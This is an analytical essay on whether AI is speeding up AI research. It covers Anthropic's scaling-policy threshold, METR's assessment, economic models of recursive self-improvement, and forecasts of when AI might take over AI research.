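Anthropic has committed to deciding when AI has "dramatically accelerated" the company's progress. This threshold is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risk as its models improve, and crossing it brings extra duties. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the July version as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must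 plausibly be AI automating research rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

The company's stated position moved quickly over the following months:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of the same report | Central estimate just below 2, with more than 2 plausible |
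| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| By early November | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
| Early November | Share-offering filing | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | Amendment to the filing | The threshold is met, on the basis of expected future models |

In a system card, a developer describes a model and its tests. The August and September figures measure different things, so the lower one in September doesn't mean that research had slowed. In August, according to Benzinga's (2026) summary of the report, Anthropic was comparing the speed of its research with how fast it would go without AI. The 1.7 in the Haiku card, like METR's 1.9, compares the recent rise in capabilities with the earlier rise. METR's figure is higher because it includes the newest unreleased models.

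The two versions of the August report differ more in emphasis than in substance. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called the estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two "seems plausible". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public version did say that Anthropic had become less confident because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

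In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also wrote that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (KSL).

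Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version. Based on the public version, she thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by early November. Anthropic did not quite concede this in its amendment of 10 November. The policy covers progress that Anthropic observes or expects, so the company could declare the threshold met based on models it had yet to build, without saying that its current progress had doubled.

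The policy also uses a different baseline from METR. METR's comparison runs from March 2024 to October 2025, and by 2025 coding agents were already writing whole files at Anthropic. If AI was speeding up research during that period, the policy's baseline, which is meant to exclude such help, would be lower than METR's and the threshold easier to reach. If Anthropic had sustained a faster rate earlier, the threshold would be harder to reach. A central estimate of two, with 1.3 not ruled out, is too close to the threshold and too uncertain for measurement alone to show whether it has been reached.

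### Evidence of a steadier pace

Epoch AI's index for the whole industry shows no recent doubling in the rate of improvement. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. By dprkay's reading of METR's chart, the trend line for Anthropic's recent models rises by 29 points a year. Dividing that by the 1.9-fold speedup gives an earlier rate of about 15 points a year. If the two scales are comparable, Anthropic used to improve at about the industry's pace and now improves about twice as fast.

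Several things could explain the difference. Epoch's index covers only released models, so it misses the unreleased ones that most steepen Anthropic's line. Anthropic may have pulled ahead in its use of AI for research. It may also have been catching up with competitors, in which case its scores could rise quickly even if the industry's best score did not. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers does not settle the question. METR suggests it could mean either that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the change, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make comparisons with them misleading.

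In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score on the same index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. At Anthropic, people were then still copying short snippets from chatbots into their editors, so AI's help with research is unlikely to explain most of that rise. Benchmark growth can therefore nearly double for other reasons. METR tries to rule out such reasons for 2026, but mainly with evidence that Anthropic removed.

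Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued more broadly against an intelligence explosion in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, although the general index kept rising. If AI were getting much better at the work that produces new models, one would expect those results to improve. His reading fits the later results less well, since the steepest part of METR's chart consists of another company's models, which the public had not seen. AI could also speed up research a great deal by doing more of the routine work, without getting better at the hardest tasks.

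The index consists of benchmarks, which favour tasks whose answers a machine can check. Reinforcement learning also works best on these tasks, so models may improve faster on the index than in general. Forecasting AI Futures adds that Anthropic may optimise more for the benchmarks it uses internally, which would raise its own version of the index above independent measurements. METR says its estimate could be too high partly because of the focus on checkable tasks, and partly because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the true earlier rate were 18 points a year instead of 15, the acceleration would be 1.6 times instead of 1.9.

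METR lists errors in the other direction too. Some growth rates rose again shortly before the assessment ended, and the index has at times understated how much more useful the models had become in practice. Revenue is a measure of usefulness that doesn't rely on benchmarks, but growth in total revenue can speed up even if no company grows faster than before. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026. OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's about 10 times, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share of the revenue rises.

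The pace of progress could have doubled at Anthropic while staying steady across the industry. METR's account explains why the newest internal models are above the old trend, and why this lasted longer than the effect of a single jump would have. The steadier account explains why so little of the speedup appears in the public record, but it holds only if those three models' results reflect a temporary lead or are a product of the benchmarks. Independent tests of the same models on work that can't be checked quickly would help to decide between the two accounts.

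OpenAI has proposed a measure that avoids some of these problems. In November it published how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved over time and called on other developers to do the same, according to thezvi, in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A value of 8 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Any sufficiently new text can serve as the test, so the measure doesn't favour tasks with checkable answers. But it covers only pretraining, so it would miss whatever AI contributes to later training.

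## Gradual or sudden: what decides the speed

METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace. The pace could stay at twice the old rate, fall back, or keep rising. That depends both on how much of the research AI does and on whether each improvement speeds up research more than using up the easy ideas slows it down.

### Three ways to go faster

In steady exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time, say a year. A one-off speed-up shortens that time once, perhaps to six months, and later doublings either stay that short or gradually slow back toward the old pace. In the third pattern, each doubling is shorter than the last, so progress keeps accelerating even if nobody adds people or chips.

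*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why a machine that can design better machines need not lead to the third pattern, contrary to Good's argument of 1965. If AI took over all research tomorrow and worked as fast as the staff it replaced, research would not speed up. If it worked ten times as fast, the pace would rise tenfold but could then decline as good ideas became harder to find.

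This difference is easy to miss because researchers use the same terms in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues call the third pattern "self-sustaining acceleration" and use "intelligence explosion" only for a model in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time. Other researchers use the term for any episode that compresses years of progress into months, which a large one-off speed-up could also do. Two members of Cunningham's team explain in a note for METR (2026) that they stopped using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because its definitions conflict.

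### When doublings get shorter

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones introduced an equation for how research effort turns into better technology. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how researchers have applied it to AI. Let *A* be the efficiency of the software, so that when *A* doubles, the same chips do twice as much work. Let *R* be research effort. Leaving out a constant,

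$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta} R^{\lambda}$$

The number *λ*, which is at most 1, measures how well researchers work in parallel. At *λ* = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. At *λ* = 0.5 they make only 1.4 times as much, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. The number *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

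$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

With a fixed human staff, *R* stays the same while *A* rises, so growth slows down. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to

$$A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

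Each doubling of *A* therefore takes 2<sup>*β*−*λ*</sup> times as long as the one before. Doublings get shorter only if *λ* is greater than *β*, meaning that the extra research effort outweighs the extra difficulty. With *λ* = 1 and a first doubling of six months, small differences in *β* have large effects:

| | *β* = 0.8 | *β* = 1 | *β* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 13% shorter | The same | 15% longer |
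| Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000 times) | 35 months | 60 months | 121 months |
| Time for 20 doublings (about 1 million times) | 43 months | 120 months | 50 years |
| Time for all further doublings | 46 months | No limit | No limit |

In the first column, the doubling times never add up to more than 6/(1 − 2<sup>−0.2</sup>), or about 46 months, however many doublings there are. The model therefore implies that software becomes infinitely efficient at that point. Ord suspects that everyone working on such models expects them to stop matching reality before then, as exponential models of population growth do. But a model that fails at a billion times today's efficiency could still be right about the first millionfold gain.

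*β* is positive in all three columns, so ideas get harder to find in each. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues more generally that progress can accelerate over calendar time even as each further improvement takes more work, provided that the capacity to do the work grows faster than the work required.

The threshold also matters less for the next few years than the table suggests. Suppose software was doubling every six months before automation, and automation immediately makes research ten times as fast, with *β* at 1.2. The first doubling then takes 0.6 months, and each one after that takes 15% longer than the last. Ten doublings take about a year instead of five. Anyone living through this growth would probably call it sudden, even though it is fizzling out by the strict definition.

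### Estimates of the return to research

The ratio *λ*/*β* is the return to research, and doublings shorten when it exceeds 1. Researchers can estimate it without measuring *λ* and *β* separately. If software has improved at a steady rate, the growth rate in the second equation was constant, which requires *λ* times the growth of *R* to equal *β* times the growth of *A*. So

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

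where *g<sub>A</sub>* and *g<sub>R</sub>* are the yearly growth rates of software efficiency and research effort, on a logarithmic scale.

Both rates are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates in which the efficiency of pretraining improved 3 times a year, or 2.5 times at the scale of the largest models, and one in which the efficiency of all stages of training together improved 10 times a year. Staff numbers at the leading companies grew two to three times a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3 times. Combining these figures gives very different returns:

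| Software efficiency each year | Return if research effort doubles each year | Return if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 times | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues assume both rates are 3, which makes the return exactly 1. According to a Chinese report by 董, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a September 2026 paper on intelligence explosions cites higher central estimates, about 1.2 to 1.9, from the history of three areas of AI research.

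Researchers disagree partly because they count different things as software progress. Pretraining alone has improved more slowly than the whole process, which includes reinforcement learning. Research effort can also be measured in different ways. Counting only people gives slower growth in effort and hence a higher return, but it ignores the contribution of the computing power used for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

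These estimates also all come from years in which staff and chips grew together. A software-driven explosion would involve a huge increase in researchers with hardly any more chips. The historical record contains no example of that, so more precise figures would not solve this problem.

### How much research a better model adds

The simple model assumes that software twice as efficient provides twice the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with two quantities that somebody could measure. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

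$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} \cdot \varepsilon_{R,C} \cdot \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The last factor is how much more efficient software raises a model's capabilities. They measure capabilities on Epoch AI's index and put this factor at about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The middle factor is how much each of those points increases research effort. For the return to be 1, those 4.5 points must roughly double research effort, or increase it by about 15% per point.

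To see how far off this is, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clearly established benefit for engineers. The newer model scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff had by then reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues advise against taking that figure at face value, but even if it is accurate, productivity rose by only about 9% per point. They conclude that the feedback was too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, although it was probably getting stronger.

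That conclusion is fragile. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year while research effort triples, the return is 2.1 and the threshold drops from 15% to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But a twofold productivity gain over the same 16 points, which is more realistic, would lower the 9% to about 4%. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, so the current figure would be well above it if most of the gain came with the last few models. The METR note calls the calibration "very loose" and says it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

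### A million researchers and the same chips

AIs that do research need computing power both to run themselves and to run their experiments. If AI increased the research workforce a thousandfold on the same chips, each researcher would have at most a thousandth of the former computing power for experiments. Whether that would stop them depends on how far thinking can replace experimenting. A better-informed researcher might skip nine experiments out of ten, or get the same information from smaller ones, but would still have to test ideas eventually.

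Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, *σ*. For labour *L* and experimental computing *E* that start out equally important, a standard formula is

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

If *L* rises a thousandfold and *E* stays the same, research effort rises as follows:

| *σ* | How easily labour replaces computing | Rise in research effort |
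|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | With difficulty | 2 times |
| 1 | Moderately (the limit of the formula as *ρ* approaches 0) | 32 times |
| 2 | Easily | 266 times |

At *σ* = 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers could only double research effort. The value of *σ* could therefore determine whether automating research produces an explosion or a modest speed-up, but nobody knows what it is. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it from changes in the relative price of labour and computing. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

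The same records of staff and spending imply different values of *σ* depending on how large an experiment has to be. If ideas can be tested at a fixed, small size, the growing stock of chips has let researchers run many more experiments. But most of that growth went into bigger experiments, not more of them, if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. A company could settle much of this by randomly varying how much labour and computing its teams get, but that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method: asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

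Better software may also need larger training runs to show its advantage. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability is

$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

where *T* is training compute. With *T* fixed at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, and raising it further does nothing. Gundlach and colleagues found evidence of a milder effect of this kind, with faster progress at large scale than at small. But companies may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. Researchers with no prospect of more chips would look for methods that make better use of small ones.

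In practice the stock of chips will not stay fixed, and that changes what happens below the threshold. If AI does all the research and computing power grows at a steady rate *g<sub>C</sub>*, the simple model settles at

$$g_A = \frac{r}{1-r}\, g_C$$

where *r* is the return to research and is less than 1. At *r* = 0.5, software improves as fast as the stock of chips grows, and at *r* = 0.8 four times as fast. So a loop can be too weak to accelerate by itself and still greatly amplify the growth of hardware. Forethought, a research organisation, distinguishes this software loop from two others that could also drive an explosion. AI can speed up the supply of chips as well, by designing better ones or improving the tools that make them, and its revenue can pay for more of them. Cunningham and colleagues expect such economic loops to be slower. Factories and power stations take years to build,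 and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first quarter of 2026.

### The slowest step

The work that AI can't do sets a limit too, as it did for the researcher whose coding became eight times as fast. If AI does a share *f* of the work in no time and people do the rest at their old pace, the most that research can speed up is

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

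Automating 90% of the work allows at most a tenfold speed-up, and automating 99% allows at most a hundredfold one. This supports the gradual view as long as people still do a substantial part of the work, such as choosing which ideas deserve a large experiment. But a sudden change could come late, because a small increase in measured automation, from 90% to 99%, raises the limit tenfold. Automating the last 1% removes that limit and leaves computing power as the constraint.

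A similar limit applies to the software. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the computing, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Overall efficiency then follows

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

and even an infinite improvement in *A*<sub>2</sub> only doubles *A*. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt: progress accelerates while AI works through the part it is good at, then stalls until AI can improve the other part. They expect the biggest gains where checking is cheap, as in making models run faster, and smaller ones in designing new architectures.

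METR has tested how soon agents run out of easy improvements. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that each further 1% of speed took people about 16 hours, or about $2,500, most of it spent on ideas that failed. Six AI models then each started from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found some improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than the returns on human labour did.

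Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples and leaves the rest. If that describes AI research in general, spending more on the same agents soon becomes pointless, and further progress requires a model that can find harder improvements. The evidence comes from one contest on one small model that many people had already tried to improve, and the agents predate GPT-6 Astra. Still, it suggests that a million copies of a present-day agent would be worth far less than a million researchers.

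### How long each cycle takes

A new model has to finish training before it can do any research. The discussion so far has left out this delay and treated improvement as continuous, as if better software helped with research as soon as somebody thought of it. Ord calls the time it takes to go once round the loop the generation time, and he shows that including it changes the mathematics substantially.

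Take the first case from the earlier table, with *λ* = 1 and *β* = 0.8, but let a new version take over the research only every six months. Within each six months, software improves at the speed that the equation gives for the version at the start. Starting from 1, its efficiency would be:

| Time | Continuous improvement | A new version every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 24 months | 38 | 9.6 |
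| 36 months | 1,800 | 42 |
| 42 months | 137,000 | 100 |
| 48 months | No finite value | 262 |

With a minimum cycle time, growth can't become infinite in finite time, because any finite period contains a limited number of cycles and each adds a finite amount. Ord proves that this holds however short the minimum is and however strongly the gains grow from one cycle to the next. But growth in the right-hand column is still faster than exponential, since the first cycle multiplies efficiency by 1.6 and the eighth by 2.6. A minimum cycle time therefore still allows growth that people would find alarming.

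For a true runaway, the cycles have to shrink toward zero fast enough. Ord gives an old example from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. If AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, and then think twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. Real chip factories would stop this early. Ord also discusses Eth and Davidson's work on software-driven explosions. They considered systems that repeatedly shorten their own training, but they expect training time to reach a minimum.

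Improvement loops take very different amounts of time to complete a cycle. AIDE², which rewrites the code around a fixed model, tried 99 rewrites in eight days. One round of ClawLoop's training took about three days, while a new generation of models takes months and new chips take longer. The quickest loops change the least, so they seem likely to run out of improvements first. Sustained fast progress would then have to come from the slower loops, or from a way to make large changes to a model without retraining it from scratch.

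### The case for a sudden change

The most prominent statement of this case is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 28 September 2026). It has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI; Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Davidson and Eth are also authors, so the paper is not independent support for their earlier work.

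The argument starts from the fact that software can be copied. A few thousand people now do research on the most advanced models. Chan and colleagues argue that automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, and that each better successor would enlarge this workforce again. According to 董, the estimate assumes that the AI matches top researchers, costs about as much to run as today's leading models, and runs on chips that a single leading company already has. A company would also not have to train each new AI researcher separately, because one improved model upgrades every copy.

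AI research suits this kind of feedback better than most fields because it happens almost entirely on computers and many experiments return a score. Chan and colleagues consider AI research the most likely source of an intelligence explosion because AI already helps improve its own technology and companies can quickly put an improved system to work, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*.

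By the paper's calculation, if AI did all the research and returns stayed at 1.2 to 1.9, the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half, so that a year of today's progress would take about five weeks. With a six-month first doubling and *λ* = 1, the simple equation gives a slower tenfold rise, taking about 19 months at a return of 1.9 and 50 months at 1.2. The loop would need a faster start to get there in a year and a half across most of that range, and a sudden increase in the workforce might provide one.

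The simple equation may also underestimate the speed of progress, because it includes only the number of AI researchers the chips can run. Ord points out that it therefore models an explosion in labour, in which the researchers never become cleverer. Real systems could become both more numerous and more capable. A cleverer system might need fewer experiments, which would weaken the objection about computing power, and might find improvements that present agents miss.

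Chan and colleagues say that limited hardware, the difficulty of automating everything and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). They see only preliminary evidence that the feedback could overcome these obstacles. They argue for acting now partly because governments would have little chance to respond once such an acceleration had begun.

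### The case for a gradual change

The strongest version of the gradual view accepts that AI will do most of the research, but holds that other constraints will then limit the pace of progress. Researchers would share a fixed stock of chips and have to wait to run experiments. Agents would use up the improvements that are easy to check. Further progress would depend on larger training runs, which need chips and electricity, and on data about things a computer can't test by itself.

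On this view, automation also arrives in pieces, and each piece shifts the bottleneck to another stage of research. When coding gets faster, researchers spend more time waiting for experiments, and when experiments get faster, they have more results to interpret. A series of these one-off speed-ups would look like acceleration for some years, though none would set off the next. Some observers go further and regard AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools, according to a workshop report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

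An acceleration could also be narrow. The loop needs only the skills that improve algorithms, and Cunningham and colleagues show that these could accelerate while broader abilities do not. Models might then improve very quickly at programming and mathematics but much more slowly at work whose quality takes months to judge. If good research depends on some of the abilities that improve slowly, the loop would eventually slow down too.

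The case for gradual improvement is weakened by the fact that each obstacle it relies on could be overcome. Better judgement can reduce the number of experiments needed, and revenue can buy chips. Cunningham and colleagues examined the main bottlenecks and did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them. But sudden improvement would require all of these obstacles to be overcome at about the same time, which weakens the case for it. Present evidence seems to favour further one-off speed-ups, possibly large ones, over runaway improvement, but it comes from systems that did only part of the research.

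### What forecasters expected

*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (METR, 2025), a small survey, shows which evidence might change people's minds. Eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting, and ten "superforecasters" with strong records on other subjects, estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in effective compute before 2029. Effective compute combines growth in computing power with improvements in software. A threefold acceleration meant that it grew as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

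The experts gave this a median chance of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. A single large speed-up that lasted two years would count, so these are not forecasts of a runaway. METR warns that the sample was small and that participants' answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. They answered in 2025, before there was evidence that the pace at Anthropic had doubled.

The participants then reconsidered their forecasts, supposing that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. Success on day-long research tasks would have changed their forecasts little, since many participants already expected it by 2027. The two groups still disagreed sharply about the consequences. Superforecasters put the chance of each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling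 or halving within a year, below 0.5%, and experts above 18%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration did not close that gap, partly because the superforecasters expected physical constraints and human intervention to limit the effects on the rest of the world.

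## When the loop might close

Forecasts of when AI will take over AI research, or match people at nearly everything, range from early 2027 to the middle of the century. Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different events. Many also changed their forecasts in November 2026, so the month a forecast was made matters almost as much as who made it.

### What each forecast dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks several milestones. An "automated coder" can do all of a company's programming, though people may still choose every experiment. The next milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", which Lifland and colleagues define as roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The last is an AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks and could do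 all white-collar work.

Reaching one of these milestones would not by itself close the loop. A company with a superhuman AI researcher could still have people review every successor. A company could also stop reviewing while its system was weaker, and end up with worse models. Jack Clark of Anthropic made the forecast that comes closest to describing a closed loop. In May 2026, The Decoder reported his probabilities for a successor built with no human involvement.

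OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment" by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. The date is a target, so it has no probability attached.

Other forecasts are about general AI, which can be much harder to achieve. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports estimates from the institute's panel, using a definition that requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has separate questions for "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system".

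| Event | Forecast | Forecaster | Month in 2026 | Condition or basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor built with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, roughly 60% by the end of 2028 | Jack Clark | May | Personal estimate |
| Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | OpenAI | September | Company target |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues | November | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
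| Superhuman AI researcher | Median of February 2027 | The AI Futures Project's model | November | AI already makes progress 1.7 times as fast |
| AI that can do all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues | November | Presumably no deliberate slowdown |
| Claude leads Anthropic's research, then does nearly all of it | Mid-2027, then plausibly the end of 2027 | Benjamin Todd | November | Anthropic's automation data stay on trend |
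| "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | Metaculus | July | About 1,800 forecasters |
| "First general AI system" | October 2032 | Metaculus | July | About 1,900 forecasters |
| General AI, demanding definition | Median of 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters | Forecasting Research Institute | April to May | It arrives before 2100 |

The condition in the last row makes the date earlier. The panel's median chance of general AI before 2100 was 80%, which implies a chance of about 40% by 2050, so without the condition the experts' median would fall after 2050. The three forecasts of general AI predate GPT-6 Astra and METR's report.

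### What METR's report changed

In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the AI Futures Project, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By 10 November he and his co-authors all thought one was likely to arrive in 2027. They name METR's report as the biggest reason for the change. They infer from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. In even their most aggressive August forecast, the chance of this was less than 4%.

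A factor of 1.7 or 2 may not sound like enough to move a forecast by more than a year. Cotra explains why it can. With computing power growing no faster than before, methods have to advance two to three times as fast for overall progress to double, and they depend on experiments as well as on researchers' work. In a simple model that gives these two equal weight, with the computing for experiments on its old trend, a gain of *m* in methods requires a gain in researchers' work of

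$$L = m^2$$

So the researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. In its August update, the AI Futures Project reported Kokotajlo's estimate that AI sped up coding alone by only a factor of two.

Because the speedup in methods is squared, the result is very sensitive to METR's figure. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose equations for intelligence explosions appeared earlier, thinks Anthropic's test scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast once he allows for the unusually large training run behind Claude Mythos. If half of progress comes from computing power, methods would then have to advance 1.8 times as fast instead of three, and researchers' work 3.2 times as fast instead of nine. 80,000 Hours reports Ord's objection along with a reply from the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris,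 who says that METR based its conclusion mainly on other reasons, which Anthropic removed, leaving only the scores.

Shlegeris now sees about a one in three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within a year. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who says he was seriously wrong about 2026, says the report makes superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, is more cautious in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

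These revisions are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they respond largely to one report, and most of that report's evidence is not public. Several of the forecasters also influence one another's work. Cotra thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her post, and also thanks Greenblatt for help with the modelling. Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting, but that they should have shortened their forecasts months earlier.

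### A curve through two points

Many of the near dates come from extending a trend. Anthropic's index of how much of its AI research Claude leads is a good example, since it rose from about 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. One way to extend it is with a logistic curve, which starts slowly, steepens and then levels off:

$$p(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

Here *p* is the share at time *t*, *K* is the ceiling, *k* sets the steepness and *t*<sub>0</sub> is when the share reaches half the ceiling. With a ceiling of 100%, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) rises by the same amount each month. It rose from −4.60 in February to −1.05 in August, or 0.59 a month. At that rate it reaches 2.20, which corresponds to a share of 90%, five and a half months after August. A straight line through the February and August shares rises by about 4.2 percentage points a month and reaches 90% more than 15 months after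 August.

| Curve through the data | Share in December 2026 | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, from 1% in February | 79% | Around February 2027 |
| Logistic, from 0.1% in February | 95% | Late November 2026 |
| Logistic, from 1%, with a ceiling of 50% | 47% | Never |
| Straight line, from 1% | 43% | Late 2027 |

Anthropic gave the February figure only as "under 1%", so the starting value could have been 0.1%. That small change moves the projected date more than two months earlier, to one that has already passed. The ceiling matters much more, because if half of the work can't be automated, the curve can pass through the same two points and never get near 90%. A December reading could soon rule out the steepest curves, but it would barely help distinguish a straight line from a curve that is about to level off.

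Even an accurate forecast of the index would not show when the loop will close, because the index counts supervised work. Anthropic says the share of work that Claude does fully autonomously is still zero, so there is no trend to extrapolate. The ratings also come from Anthropic's own models, and the index would rise if a newer model rated the same work as more independent. And the last 10% could include choosing the research direction or deciding that a successor is good enough to replace its predecessor.

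Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation, which also relies on Anthropic's data. Lifland and colleagues estimate in three ways when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. Extending Anthropic's automation levels gives late 2027. Extending the recent improvement in "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027, and extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028. None of the three estimates includes any further speed-up from automation, so the dates would be too late if the trends are otherwise right.

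Their February 2027 median comes from a fuller model that simulates many possible futures. The forecasters kept only the futures in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026, but these were very unlikely under the model. Such a result means that either something unlikely happened or the model is wrong, and discarding the simulations that don't fit helps only if the model is right. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in their model and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later.

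### Reasons to expect a later date

Peter Bentley told Live Science that the idea of AI producing better and better AIs by itself is "nonsense". He thinks self-improving AI would also need better hardware and real-world testing. He points out that programs have refined themselves through feedback for decades, as in evolutionary computation. Doing the research that leads to a more powerful successor is a much harder problem.

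So far, hardware has not been the obstacle Bentley expects. Anthropic's progress appears to have sped up without faster growth in training compute, and METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during its assessment, so this is not a confident forecast. It also covers only a year, which is too short to support a forecast that runs to 2028.

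Bentley's point about real-world testing has better support. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark results with records of work inside AI companies. Agents succeed on 80% of real tasks only when those tasks would take a person no more than about 16 minutes at OpenAI or nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure.

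Part of this gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR's benchmark uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast. That could reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold. Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from Redwood Research, reaches a similar figure by another route, putting the gap between METR's tasks and randomly chosen work inside AI companies at a factor of two or three.

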